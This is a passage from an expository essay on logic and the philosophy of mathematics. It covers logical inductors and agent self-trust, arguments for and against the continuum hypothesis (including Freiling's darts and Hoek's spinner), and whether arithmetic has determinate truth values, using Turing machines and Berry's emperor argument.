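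A probability assignment that satisfies this principle exists for any consistent theory of the right kind. The proof maps each coherent assignment to the assignments that describe it accurately. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some assignment accurately describes itself, but the proof doesn't give a way to compute one.

The approach has other drawbacks. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every such assignment gives all its probability to nonstandard models. The sentence G shows part of the reason. In any model where G is true, G's probability is below 0.3 but above 0.299, 0.2999 and so on. The gap is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n, which is possible only if the model contains nonstandard integers. The assignment also violates Gaifman's condition. For each n, the agent is certain that G's probability is within 1/n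 of 0.3. But it gives probability at most 0.7 to the claim that this holds for every n, because G's probability would then be exactly 0.3, which would make G false.

The agent also can't believe in general that it is a reasoner of this kind. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* considers a version of the reflection principle stated in the agent's own language as a single claim about all sentences. An agent whose probabilities are coherent and satisfy the original principle must assign probability 0 to the claim that they are coherent and satisfy this internal version. Christiano, Fallenstein and the post's author had hoped that the agent could give this claim a small positive probability and then gain more trust in itself by conditioning on it, but an agent can't condition on a claim to which it assigns probability 0.

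Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the danger of too much trust either. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the probabilistic system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

### How logical inductors trust themselves

A logical inductor is computable, unlike the assignment of Christiano and colleagues, and it learns to trust its axioms without becoming certain of Con(T). If T is consistent and f is any computable function, the probability that the inductor gives on day n to

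"no proof of a contradiction in T has f(n) symbols or fewer"

approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if f grows extremely fast, such as 10 to the power of 10ⁿ. Each of these sentences is a theorem of T, since a computer can check all the proofs up to any given length, and inductors learn to believe such a series of theorems early.

The same argument applies to axioms other than the inductor's own. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA learns to expect no contradiction in ZFC within any such bound. A reasoner that assumed every system was consistent until it found a contradiction could do this too. But if an efficient program generates a series of inconsistent systems, a logical inductor also learns to distrust the nth system by day n, even if that system's shortest contradiction is too long to find by then.

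This is often all the agent needs to know. Suppose the next agent in the game with the exploding agents searches for proofs only up to a certain length. Continuing is then dangerous only if T has a contradiction that this search could find. If continuing always earned 1/2, an agent that used a logical inductor's probabilities would eventually continue, even if a designer had fixed its belief in Con(T) at 0.3. In the original game, where the earnings halve each time, the agent is not guaranteed to continue, because the risk it perceives shrinks towards 0 but may do so more slowly than the earnings.

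An agent that relies on proofs can't take this shortcut as easily. For any given length, T proves that no proof up to that length derives a contradiction, but the obvious way to prove this checks every candidate proof and takes far longer than the search it would show to be safe.

Logical inductors also learn to trust their own later beliefs. Roughly, conditional on its probability for a sentence being above 0.7 on some later day, an inductor now gives that sentence a probability of about 0.7 or more. It can therefore defer to its later beliefs without knowing what it will have discovered by then. The theorem uses a gradual threshold because a sharp one would fail for a sentence that means "on that later day, my probability for this sentence will be below 0.7". Learning that the later probability was above 0.7 would show that the sentence was false.

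This trust applies to beliefs on particular later days. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asks whether an inductor over PA could also trust the values its beliefs converge to. PA would have to prove that these limits exist, and the inductor's beliefs would have to match its expectations of them.

Garrabrant gives an example of how this can fail, using an inductor that sets all its probabilities to 0 forever if it ever finds a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, this never happens, but the added instruction lets PA prove that the limits exist either way. The inductor's probability for an obvious truth such as "0 = 0" approaches 1. But PA proves that the limit is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so the inductor's expectation of the limit approaches its probability for Con(PA). If that probability settled at 0.3, the inductor would be almost certain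 that 0 = 0, yet its expectation of the limit would be about 0.3. A commenter proposed a different inductor that would continue with arbitrary consistent beliefs after finding a contradiction, but then found an error in the proof that it worked.

These results concern beliefs, and it takes further work to show that an agent that acts on such beliefs will approve successors like itself. The index *Tiling agents* lists two 2018 posts on the subject, one of them called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to agents that maximise expected utility and sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of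 updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

An agent that weighs probabilities can approve a successor without proving Con(T). But it still needs a high credence in Con(T) to continue in the original game, where the next agent's search has no limit, and its designer has to justify that credence with reasons from outside T.

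## Whether evidence can support or undermine the continuum hypothesis

A designer who wants to justify a high credence in Con(ZFC) can point out that a century of work in set theory has produced no contradiction. CH has no such record, so an agent has to base its credence in CH on another kind of evidence. Suppose CH is either true or false, as the universe view holds.

An agent with a credence of 0.6 in CH, or odds of 3 to 2, stakes its 40 units on CH. It will stop staking if its odds fall below 2 to 3, which requires evidence more than 2.25 times as likely if CH is false as if it is true. An agent with a credence of 0.3 needs evidence about 1.6 times as likely if CH is true as if it is false to start staking. Scientists often find much stronger evidence than this. But writers on CH don't give such ratios for their arguments, so any figure for how far an argument should move an agent is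 only an illustration.

### Axioms as laws of nature

Gödel thought that mathematicians could accept an axiom because of its consequences, even if it wasn't obvious in itself. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, trace this idea to Bertrand Russell, who in 1907 compared axioms to the general laws of a science. On Russell's view, mathematicians believe an axiom because it implies things they already find plausible, much as physicists believe a law because it predicts what they observe.

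The main success of this approach concerns the projective sets. The simplest of these are the projections, or shadows, on a line of sets in the plane or in space that can be built from simple shapes by countably many operations. Repeatedly taking complements and projections gives the others. In the early twentieth century Nikolai Luzin proved that the simplest projective sets are measurable, meaning that the standard theory of length can assign them a length. He asked whether all projective sets are measurable, but ZFC does not settle the question. If V = L, some are not, including some just beyond the sets that Luzin dealt with.

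Projective Determinacy, the axiom about infinite two-player games, gives the opposite answer. In these games the players take turns choosing the digits of a real number, and the first player wins if the number belongs to a certain projective set. The axiom states that one player always has a winning strategy, which implies that all projective sets are measurable. It also settles most of the other classical questions about projective sets, such as whether one can always choose one point from each vertical slice of a projective set in the plane so that the chosen points form a projective set.

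Donald Martin, John Steel and Woodin showed in the 1980s that large cardinal axioms imply Projective Determinacy, an axiom about infinite games. Koellner adds that his broader form of this axiom is equivalent to the existence of certain inner models, smaller universes inside the universe of sets, that contain large cardinals. Infinite games and enormous sets seem unrelated, so the connection between them counts in favour of both ideas. Set theorists are also very confident that the theories involved are consistent. Woodin announced in 2006 that if anyone found a contradiction in one of them, he would resign his post and ask that it go to the person who found the contradiction.

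An agent that finds these consequences plausible could reasonably become much more confident in Projective Determinacy, but this wouldn't give it evidence for or against CH.

### Why the same method stalls at CH

Gödel suggested in 1946 that true axioms about large cardinals might decide every question in set theory, and he chose CH as a test case. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed in the 1960s why these axioms don't settle CH. Forcing can make CH true or false by adding sets near the bottom of the universe, too far below a large cardinal to destroy it.

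One could still look for an axiom that does for the next layer of mathematics what Projective Determinacy does for projective sets. Koellner describes two such results, one favoring the continuum hypothesis and the other favoring its negation. Both assume large cardinals and use a logic whose consequences forcing can't change.

The first result concerns statements, such as CH, of the form "there is a set of real numbers with this property", where the property involves only real numbers. Woodin proved in 1985 that adding CH settles all such statements, and that CH is essentially the only statement of this form that does so. The other result concerns the sets that have at most ℵ₁ members, counting members of members and so on. If a conjecture of Woodin's is true, some axiom settles everything about these sets, but every such axiom implies that CH is false.

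Completeness was one of the attractions of Projective Determinacy. If completeness is also evidence of truth in the case of the continuum hypothesis (CH), an agent has some evidence for CH and some against it, with no agreed way to compare their strength.

### Martin's Maximum and Ultimate-L

Some of the leading axioms that go beyond large cardinals also imply CH, while others imply its negation. Martin's Maximum belongs to a family of axioms expressing the idea that "a maximal amount of certain forcing has been done", as *Separating Maximality Principles* (2025) puts it. Forcing adds a generic object that meets a long list of requirements. Under Martin's Maximum, for a very wide class of forcings and any ℵ₁ of these requirements, the universe already contains an object that meets them all.

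Martin's Maximum contradicts CH. Cohen's forcing can add a new real number that meets the requirement "differ from r" for each existing real number r. If CH were true, there would be only ℵ₁ such requirements, so Martin's Maximum would imply that the universe already contains a real number meeting all of them. That number would differ from every real number, including itself, which is impossible. A harder proof shows that Martin's Maximum implies there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

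Martin's Maximum has the kind of support that Gödel had in mind. *Compactness for small cardinals in mathematics* (2025) surveys principles by which a large structure has a property if its smaller parts do. It finds that Martin's Maximum unifies almost all of the surveyed principles under which there are ℵ₂ real numbers. David Asperó and Ralf Schindler strengthened the case in a 2021 paper, which *Extendible cardinals, and Laver-generic large cardinal axioms for extendibility* (2025) cites. They proved that a strong form of Martin's Maximum implies the axiom (∗), which Woodin had reached by a different route and which also implies that there are ℵ₂ real numbers.

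*Cardinal Characteristics and Computability* (2025) describes how Woodin developed evidence against CH and then, around 2010, began looking for an alternative to V = L that would keep CH without ruling out large cardinals. The resulting axiom, V = Ultimate-L, implies CH. Its appeal is that it would also give a detailed picture of the whole universe of sets, as V = L does.

Whether it can do this is still open, and much depends on Woodin's HOD Conjecture. A set belongs to HOD if it, its members, their members and so on can each be defined using only the ordinals (the numbers that count the stages of the universe). Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, a very strong kind of large cardinal, then HOD is either very close to the whole universe or very far from it. The conjecture is that ZFC can prove that HOD is close to the universe. *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting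 cardinals* (2026) notes that the conjecture has deep connections with the construction of L-like models for supercompact cardinals, the step Woodin's programme needs.

Recent work has given set theorists new reasons to doubt the HOD Conjecture. Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke introduced exacting cardinals, whose existence implies that some sets lie outside HOD and so contradicts V = Ultimate-L. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) reports that the HOD Conjecture fails if there is a strongly compact cardinal below an exacting one. But set theorists haven't settled whether the conjecture is true, and *The Contingent HOD Dichotomy* (November 2026) still presents it as a conjecture.

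Another family of axioms, the Laver-generic large cardinal axioms, leaves more options open. According to the survey of compactness principles, these axioms allow the continuum to have size ℵ₁, ℵ₂ or a weakly inaccessible size, which is too large to reach by repeatedly moving to the next size or by taking limits of shorter sequences of smaller sizes.

An agent could use this research as evidence about CH. Suppose it gives credence 0.3 to V = Ultimate-L, 0.3 to Martin's Maximum and 0.4 to neither being true, and considers CH as likely as not if neither is true. Its credence in CH is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so it stakes its units. If someone refuted the HOD Conjecture, the agent might lower its credence in V = Ultimate-L to 0.1 and raise the other two in proportion. Its credence in CH would then fall to about 0.36, and it would keep its units. If someone instead completed Woodin's programme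 and the agent's credence in V = Ultimate-L rose to 0.5, its credence in CH would rise to about 0.64.

A theorem that doesn't settle CH could therefore change the agent's decision, but only if the agent takes an axiom's success at organising mathematics as evidence that the axiom is true. Someone who prefers Martin's Maximum may not be persuaded by the virtues of V = Ultimate-L.

### Whether intuitions can play the part of observations

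Ash and Clarke-Doane think that the comparison between axioms and laws of nature breaks down because people who disagree about axioms often disagree about the data as well. In physics, those who believe in dark matter and those who would rather change the laws of gravity disagree about what most of the matter in the universe is, but they agree about what the telescopes show. The rival interpretations of quantum mechanics are also meant to explain the same experiments.

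Ash and Clarke-Doane give many examples of mathematicians whose intuitions differ. Keith Devlin found V = L a natural axiom that tends to give the correct answers, whereas most set theorists find its consequences implausible. Harvey Friedman reported that mathematicians like himself have no direct intuitions about complicated sets of real numbers. Edward Nelson doubted the principle of induction for whole numbers, and Doron Zeilberger denies that every whole number has a successor. Set theorists can't dismiss these people as scientists might dismiss a faulty observation. Colour-blind scientists usually accept that other people can see differences they can't, but Nelson didn't think he was missing something about induction.

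Koellner has cited the wide acceptance of Projective Determinacy among set theorists who know the case for it in detail. Ash and Clarke-Doane reply that evolution gives us some reason to expect people to perceive their surroundings accurately, but we have no comparable reason to expect true intuitions about sets to be popular. Mathematicians' intuitions often seem to depend on where they trained. Koellner studied with Woodin, a leading advocate of Projective Determinacy, and Ash and Clarke-Doane wonder whether he would have the same intuitions if he had studied with Ronald Jensen, who is sympathetic to V = L.

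Suppose each set theorist has a 55% chance of being right about CH. If one of them thinks CH is false, that opinion is 55/45, or about 1.2, times as likely if CH is false as if it is true. Five such opinions, reached independently, are together about 2.7 times as likely, which is enough to stop the agent with a credence of 0.6 from staking. If all five set theorists got their opinion from the same teacher, they would provide little more evidence than one. And if intuitions about CH are no more likely to be right than wrong, even a thousand independent opinions should not change the agent's credence.

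The case for Projective Determinacy is less vulnerable to this objection than any existing case for or against CH, because it rests partly on theorems that everyone accepts. Even supporters of V = L accept that several mutually contradictory strong theories all imply Projective Determinacy. But they can answer that all those theories are false, so this shared consequence would persuade only people who already think some strong theory of this kind is true.

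### Freiling's two darts

Freiling's argument against CH relies on an intuition about chance instead of sets. Suppose a function f assigns a countable set of real numbers to each real number, and two people throw darts that land on the real numbers x and y. Freiling expects y to fall outside f(x) and x to fall outside f(y), but if CH is true, some functions f make this impossible.

Mumford and Friedman defend the argument with a version based on the theory of relativity. The throwers agree on f and then move so far apart that no signal can pass between them before both have thrown. Neither throw can influence the other, so there is no reason for the second dart to land in the set that f assigns to the point the first dart hits, or vice versa. This version allows f to assign any set of length zero, which includes all countable sets.

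For many functions this is a theorem. If the set of points (x, y) with y in f(x) is measurable, it has area zero, because every vertical slice has length zero. A random point in the plane then almost certainly misses both the set and its mirror image, so both darts avoid the forbidden sets. The intuition adds something only when the set is non-measurable. Under CH, an ordering of the real numbers gives such a set. It is non-measurable because every vertical slice is countable while every horizontal slice contains all but countably many points.

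The main difficulty is that the same intuition also conflicts with other axioms. With three darts, it implies that there are at least ℵ₃ real numbers, which contradicts Martin's Maximum as well as CH. With infinitely many, it contradicts the axiom of choice. Suppose each of infinitely many throwers has a countable forbidden set that depends only on where the others' darts land. Freiling's reasoning suggests that everyone could miss their forbidden set. But choice lets us pick a representative from each group of infinite sequences that differ in only finitely many places. The other throwers' results identify the group, so we can make the numbers in its representative each thrower's forbidden set. The actual results match the representative from some point on, so every thrower after that point hits a forbidden number. The infinite hat-guessing game uses the same construction.

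Mumford and Friedman keep the intuition and give up the axiom of choice except for countable sequences of choices. An agent that is certain of ZFC can't give up choice. It knows that the intuition fails for infinitely many darts, so it should suspect that the two-dart version would seem just as convincing if it were false. Even if the intuition were twice as likely to arise if CH is false as if CH is true, a credence in CH of 0.6 would fall only to 0.43, and the agent would still stake its units. A likelihood ratio closer to 1 seems more reasonable.

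### Hoek's spinner

Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, tries to avoid this problem by arguing from the success of science. Hoek considers a spinner, such as a roulette wheel, that stops at a random angle, and makes four assumptions:

1. The spinner always picks out exactly one angle.
2. Each individual angle has a chance of 0.
3. Every set of angles has some chance of containing the result.
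4. Chances are countably additive. If a list of sets has no overlaps, the chance that the result is in one of them is the sum of their chances, even if the list is infinite.

The spinner doesn't have to be fair. Hoek shows that these assumptions and ZFC together imply that CH is false, using a version of a 1929 proof by Stefan Banach and Kazimierz Kuratowski.

Suppose CH is true, and consider infinite sequences of positive whole numbers. There are as many of these as there are real numbers, so we can order them in such a way that each has only countably many predecessors. For any countable list of sequences f₁, f₂, f₃, …, we can construct one that eventually overtakes them all, by making its nth term

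f₁(n) + f₂(n) + … + fₙ(n) + 1.

From the kth term on, this sequence is larger than fₖ. We then go through the ordering and, at each position, choose a sequence that eventually overtakes every sequence up to that position and every sequence chosen so far. The chosen sequences form a family as large as the set of real numbers. For any sequence f, all but countably many members of the family eventually overtake f.

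Pair each angle with a member of the family, so that a spin picks a member g at random. The first term of g is some whole number, so by countable additivity the chances that it is 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1. We can therefore find a number f(1) so large that g(1) has a chance of less than 1/4 of exceeding it. In the same way, we can find f(2) so that g(2) has a chance of less than 1/8 of exceeding it, then use 1/16 for the third term, and so on. The chance that g exceeds f anywhere is less than

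1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

So g has a better than even chance of never overtaking f. But only countably many members of the family fail to overtake f, and each has a chance of 0, so by countable additivity their total chance is 0. This is a contradiction, so CH is false if the four assumptions are true.

Later results by Stanisław Ulam and Solovay show that the assumptions make the continuum far larger than ℵ₂, and even than ℵ_ω, so Hoek's argument also counts against Martin's Maximum. Of the three sizes that Laver-generic axioms allow, only the weakly inaccessible one could be large enough.

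### Whether every event has a chance

The third assumption is the controversial one. Giuseppe Vitali proved in 1905 that, given the axiom of choice, no countably additive chance function can assign a chance to every set of angles and also keep each set's chance the same under rotation. Mathematicians usually keep the symmetry and assign chances only to measurable sets. Hoek instead assigns chances to every set and gives up the symmetry, accepting that a perfectly fair spinner is impossible. He thinks this is a minor drawback, since real spinners always have some small bias.

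Hoek's positive argument uses a lamp that sometimes blinks when someone presses a button, depending on a hidden random mechanism. If it blinks 81 times in 100 presses, we conclude that the chance of a blink is about 80% and expect a similar rate in future. But suppose the blink might have no chance, not even a chance of zero. We wouldn't know what to expect from such an event, so we couldn't tell whether 81 blinks counted for or against this possibility. Since scientists reason successfully from frequencies to chances, Hoek infers that every event has a chance.

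He defends countable additivity in a similar way. Suppose a shaman claims to draw whole numbers at random, with a chance of 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2, 1/16 for 3 and so on. These chances add up to only 1/2. A rival hypothesis doubles each of them, so any number the shaman draws is twice as likely on the rival. After three draws the evidence favours the rival by 8 to 1, and we knew before the first draw that it would.

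One can object that scientists need chances only for observable events. Hoek replies that this is like accepting that all observed emeralds are green while refusing to conclude anything about the rest. He admits that non-measurable sets are known to be strange in other ways, which makes the inference riskier. He calls the resulting reasons to reject CH "good, if defeasible".

If an agent is certain of ZFC, its credence in CH can't exceed 1 minus its credence that Hoek's four assumptions are all true. Suppose its credence in CH would be 0.6 if it knew that at least one assumption was false. If its credence that all four are true is 0.1, its overall credence in CH is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and it stakes its units. It should stop staking only if its credence that all four are true is above 1/3.

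### Li's reply and Solovay's model

Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, argues that the success of science gives us no reason to assign probabilities to non-measurable sets. Suppose someone claims that a lamp blinks exactly when a spinner lands on an angle in a non-measurable set A. To test this, we would have to determine whether each angle the spinner landed on was in A. Vitali's example of such a set contains one angle from each of infinitely many groups. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a selection exists but doesn't specify which angles are in it. Even if we measured an angle exactly, we couldn't tell whether it was in A. Real instruments give only a range of angles, which is always a measurable set.

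Li also argues that non-measurable sets are a by-product of the axioms mathematicians happen to use. In 1970 Solovay published a model in which every set of real numbers is measurable. Its construction assumes that an inaccessible cardinal exists. The full axiom of choice fails there, but a weaker form called dependent choice holds, which allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each can depend on the one before. This is enough for most of classical analysis and so, Li argues, for probability and statistics. A statistician working in Solovay's model would get the same practical results without encountering a non-measurable set.

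This weakens the argument from the lamp. Li points out that we compare hypotheses by how likely they make the data. A hypothesis on which blinking has no chance doesn't give the data any likelihood, so it can't fit 81 blinks as well as the hypothesis of an 80% chance does. Scientists also ignore countless other hypotheses consistent with their data, and this doesn't normally make their conclusions unjustified.

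Hoek could answer that supposing all events have chances is simpler than supposing only measurable ones do. This seems to be the best remaining support for his third assumption, but it isn't strong, because measurable and non-measurable sets differ in the respect that matters for testing. If science would have been just as successful without chances for non-measurable sets, its success has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the agent's credence in CH. Giving simplicity some weight might justify lowering that credence from 0.6 to 0.54, but hardly to below 0.4.

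Li further objects that the derivation of not-CH also uses the axiom of choice. This objection applies even if every set of angles has a chance. In Solovay's model, every set of real numbers has a length and can have a chance, yet every uncountable set of real numbers is as large as the continuum, so none has a size between the countable and the continuum. Physical evidence about a spinner can't show whether the sets of angles obey the axiom of choice, so one could accept that every set of angles has a chance and give up choice instead of CH.

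An agent that is certain of ZFC doesn't have this option, and Hoek thinks there are much better reasons to believe in choice than in CH. For an agent with some doubt about choice, the effect depends on the degree of doubt. Suppose its credence is 0.9 in choice and 0.6 in CH, and it treats them as independent. It then becomes certain that every set of angles has a chance, which rules out the combination of choice and CH. If total chances are equally likely in the remaining cases, its credence in CH falls to 0.13. But total chances require an enormous continuum if choice holds, whereas ordinary length may be enough if it fails. If total chances are ten times as likely without choice, the agent's credence in CH falls only to 0.44, its credence in choice drops to 0.26, and it still stakes its units on CH. If it had started with a credence of 0.99 in choice, its credence in CH would have fallen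 to 0.12, and it would have kept its units.

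## Whether every statement about whole numbers has a definite truth value

No calculation could settle CH, so people look to darts and spinners for evidence about it. If Con(ZFC) is false, however, a calculation could refute it, and ZFC could reproduce that calculation. So if ZFC leaves Con(ZFC) undecided, Con(ZFC) must be true, and the same holds for every universal checkable sentence. This reasoning assumes that "every whole number" has a definite meaning, which most mathematicians take for granted but some philosophers and logicians doubt.

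### What independence reveals

The opposite holds for sentences saying that some number passes a test. If the axioms leave such a sentence undecided, it is false, because if it were true, the calculation for a number that passes would prove it. The denial of Con(ZFC) is an example.

The independence of a more complex sentence doesn't settle whether it is true. The general statement about the hydra says that for every starting number of heads there is a winning sequence of moves. If it were false, some hydra would be unbeatable, but trying sequences could never show this, because there would always be longer ones left to try. This statement is independent of PA and true, as ZFC proves. Adding a redundant "for every x" to the front of the denial of Con(ZFC) gives a sentence of the same form. If ZFC is 1-consistent, that sentence is independent of ZFC and false.

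An agent can therefore use independence as evidence for a sentence which says that every whole number has some checkable property. Suppose it is 90% confident that ZFC leaves such a conjecture undecided. If it is right, the conjecture is true, so its credence in the conjecture should be at least 0.9. If it can keep 40 units or stake them on the conjecture for a return of 100, it should stake them, because the expected return is at least 90.

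### A machine that halts only if ZFC is inconsistent

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, and a rule for each combination of state and symbol specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a machine with 7,910 states that presumably runs forever, although ZFC can't prove this if ZFC is consistent. The machine's behaviour depends on a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, who hasn't published a proof of the result needed to show that ZFC can't settle the question.

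Later machines search for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Gödel's constructible universe shows that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so these machines halt if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 432-state machine from August 2025 and four smaller ones from eleven days in October 2026. People used AI models to help find or check three of those four. The smallest, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states, so it can be described with 430 rules. In November theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine, but it searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set theory.

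The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when it starts on a blank tape. Someone who knew BB(215) could settle whether the 215-state machine ever halts by running it for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt, and ZFC would be consistent. ZFC therefore can't prove the value of BB(215) unless ZFC is inconsistent. The largest value that BusyBeaverWiki lists as proved is BB(5).

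Suppose a bookmaker pays the 100 units for Con(ZFC) at once and takes them back if the machine ever halts. An agent that stakes its 40 units then ends up with 100 if ZFC is consistent and nothing if it isn't. If the agent doesn't care when it would lose the 100 units, staking is worth 100c, where c is its credence in Con(ZFC).

The record of set theory can inform this credence. Suppose the agent started at 0.5 and thinks that a century of work would have had a 90% chance of exposing a contradiction if there were one. Its credence should now be

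0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

Betting that the machine will run forever is worth about 91 units, and betting that it will halt is worth about 9. The agent should bet on the machine running forever for any prize above 44 units. The 90% figure is only an illustration, but an agent can argue for a higher or lower one based on how long contradictions in other systems went undiscovered.

### Numbers beyond all the ordinary ones

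The doubt about arithmetic begins with nonstandard models of PA. To construct one, we add to PA's axioms a new name, c, and the sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1" and so on for every ordinary number. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, and any finite number of them are true if c names a large enough ordinary number. So if PA is consistent, the enlarged system is too, and it therefore has a model. In that model, c is larger than every ordinary number, and counting down from c to c − 1, c − 2 and so on never reaches an ordinary number.

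In a model of ZFC with nonstandard numbers, a list whose length is a nonstandard number c counts as finite, which is how the model can contain a supposed proof of a contradiction. If nothing about how we use the word "finite" rules out such models, it seems Con(ZFC) could lack a definite truth value, just as CH might.

Warren and Waxman (2019), in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, mention a challenge they had developed from work by Hilary Putnam and Hartry Field. The challenge is to explain what could make our arithmetical language determinate. If human minds can't do anything that a computer couldn't, a program could list everything that our axioms and rules imply, and by Gödel's first theorem that list would leave some arithmetical sentences undecided. Even if the true numbers exist in a realm of their own, we would still have to explain how our words came to refer to them and not to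 a nonstandard structure.

One response is that we have a clear conception of the whole numbers. Feferman thought this was enough to give every arithmetical statement a definite truth value. Hamkins and Yang (2013), in *Satisfaction is not absolute*, reply that a definite structure doesn't guarantee definite truths about it. They prove that if ZFC is consistent, it has two models that have exactly the same whole numbers, addition and multiplication but differ in which arithmetical sentences are true.

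An older result by Stanisław Krajewski shows that some models of arithmetic allow two conflicting ways to label sentences as true, both of which obey the usual rules. One such rule is that "A and B" gets the label if and only if both A and B do. If a model's numbers always fixed the labels, a theorem of Evert Beth's would give us a formula of arithmetic that picks out the true sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that there is no such formula, so the numbers don't always fix the labels.

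The two models in this result disagree only on nonstandard sentences, which are longer than any ordinary number. Models with the same numbers agree on every arithmetical sentence that a person could write down, including Con(ZFC). Hamkins and Yang therefore give a reason to doubt that definite numbers are enough to yield a complete theory of arithmetical truth, but no reason to doubt the truth value of any particular sentence on which an agent could bet.

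### Counting with seconds

Field thought that physics might answer the challenge. *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field* (Franzen 1998) sets out his argument, which concerns series of events that have a first and a last member and in which any two events are at least one second apart. Field assumes that there are finite series like this of every length but no infinite ones. On that assumption, there are finitely many things of some sort if and only if we can pair each of them with a different event in such a series.

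If "event", "earlier" and "second" have definite meanings, "finitely many" seems to have one too. The nonstandard number c can't count as finite, since that would require a series of c events, spaced a second apart, with a first and a last. If "finite" is definite, the whole numbers are those with finitely many predecessors, and every arithmetical sentence is determinately true or false. Field sees no similar way to give definite content to the typical undecidable sentences of set theory, so his argument doesn't show that CH has a definite truth value.

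Franzen objects that the assumption already uses the word "finite". Someone who finds "there are finitely many numbers such that…" indeterminate has no reason to think that "there are finitely many events such that…" is any more determinate, however definite the events are. Field (1998) agreed in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"* that the argument wouldn't convince such a person. He was writing for people who are inclined to think that "finite" is determinate and are puzzled about how it could be. He thought that if the assumption about time turned out to be false, we would have to accept that "finite" is radically indeterminate.

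Berry, in *Σ⁰₁ Soundness isn't Enough*, finds a problem even for the readers Field had in mind. People who believe that the numbers match a series of moments regard this as a hypothesis about time, not as part of what they mean by "number". Berry thinks it is unacceptable that, on Field's account, we would have been talking about nonstandard numbers all along if time had a different structure but our experience were the same.

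This objection applies to an account of what "number" means, but an agent that has bet on a Turing machine may not need such an account. The bookmaker takes back the 100 units if a physical machine ever halts. That depends on events, so if facts about events are determinate, the result of the bet is too. The result could fail to match the truth value of Con(ZFC) if time ended or the machine broke down before it found a contradiction. But in those cases the agent would keep its 100 units, so its credence that it will keep them should be at least as high as its credence in Con(ZFC).

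### Why an infinitely fast computer would not help

A computer that checked the first number in one minute, the second in half a minute, the third in a quarter of a minute, and so on would have checked them all after two minutes. Philosophers of physics have described such machines in Newtonian universes and in some spacetimes that relativity allows. If one were set to search for a contradiction in ZFC and signal if it found one, the absence of a signal after two minutes would seem to show that Con(ZFC) is true and, more generally, that such questions have definite answers.

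Warren and Waxman grant, for the sake of argument, that these machines are physically possible and never malfunction. They deny that the machines would explain why arithmetic is determinate. If the machine finds no contradiction, we have reason to believe that 0 doesn't code one, that 1 doesn't, and so on for each ordinary number. But PA already proves each of those statements that is true. To conclude that no number codes a contradiction, we need a further rule, the omega rule, which lets us infer that every number has a property from the infinitely many premises that 0 has it, 1 has it, 2 has it and so on. PA together with this rule proves or refutes every arithmetical sentence, so if the rule is valid for our language, arithmetic is determinate whether or not anyone builds the machine.

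One could try to avoid the omega rule by using induction. The machine checks 0, and whenever it checks a number it checks the next, so it checks every number. But this argument applies induction to a statement about a physical machine, and the ordinary axioms of PA cover only statements about numbers. Anyone who accepts induction for every property, including physical ones, already accepts a principle that many philosophers think is strong enough to make arithmetic determinate.

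Warren and Waxman don't deny that such a computer would be useful for finding things out. With one, the bookmaker could pay out bets on consistency after two minutes. They also point out that a community could have built its arithmetic around the machine's results from the start, so that its word for "consistent" meant that the machine stays silent. Our word doesn't mean that, but a designer could define a bet or an AI system's goal by whether the machine stays silent, and so avoid the dispute about numbers.

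### An endless line of emperors

Berry argues that nobody can know that arithmetic is indeterminate, though she doesn't try to show that it is determinate. She targets the claim that, for some arithmetical sentence, we could add either the sentence or its negation to our current mathematics and speak truly in both cases. The extreme version of this claim allows any consistent addition, even the denial of Con(ZFC). Many people find it odd to accept that a system is consistent while allowing others to say truly that it isn't.

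A moderate version, which Clarke-Doane proposed but has since given up, allows only additions that never prove a false sentence of the form "some number passes this test". Con(ZFC) then still has a definite truth value, and only more complex sentences are open to choice. Berry's argument applies to both versions.

Suppose Alice adds a sentence to her arithmetic and Bob adds its negation. At least one of them, say Alice, must be using "number" for a structure that contains nonstandard numbers. Suppose also that the line of Roman emperors resumes and continues forever, with exactly one emperor for each ordinary number. If we count from 0, Augustus is emperor number 0 and Tiberius is number 1. Adding an axiom about numbers shouldn't change what "emperor" and "ruled after" mean, so this numbering is also correct in Alice's language.

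Every emperor is matched with an ordinary number, so none are left for Alice's nonstandard numbers. There is an emperor number 0, and whenever there is an emperor number n, there is an emperor number n + 1. Alice accepts induction for emperors as for everything else, so it follows that every number has an emperor. But her nonstandard numbers have none, so induction for emperors, which she was supposed to be able to keep, is false in her language.

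It follows that if Alice and Bob can both speak the truth, there is no endless line of emperors. The same argument works for any endless sequence of physical things. We can't rule out such a sequence by philosophy alone, so Berry concludes that we can't know that Alice and Bob could both be right.

The argument assumes, as many philosophers do, that we can represent a person's language by a set-theoretic model in which physical words keep their usual reference. A defender of indeterminacy could reject this assumption. Berry also admits that we don't know whether any physical things form an endless sequence, so the argument doesn't prove that arithmetic is determinate. It does show that if a designer lets an AI system choose its own answer to an arithmetical question, the system may end up with axioms that conflict with the way it counts physical things.

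### Goodsell's proof

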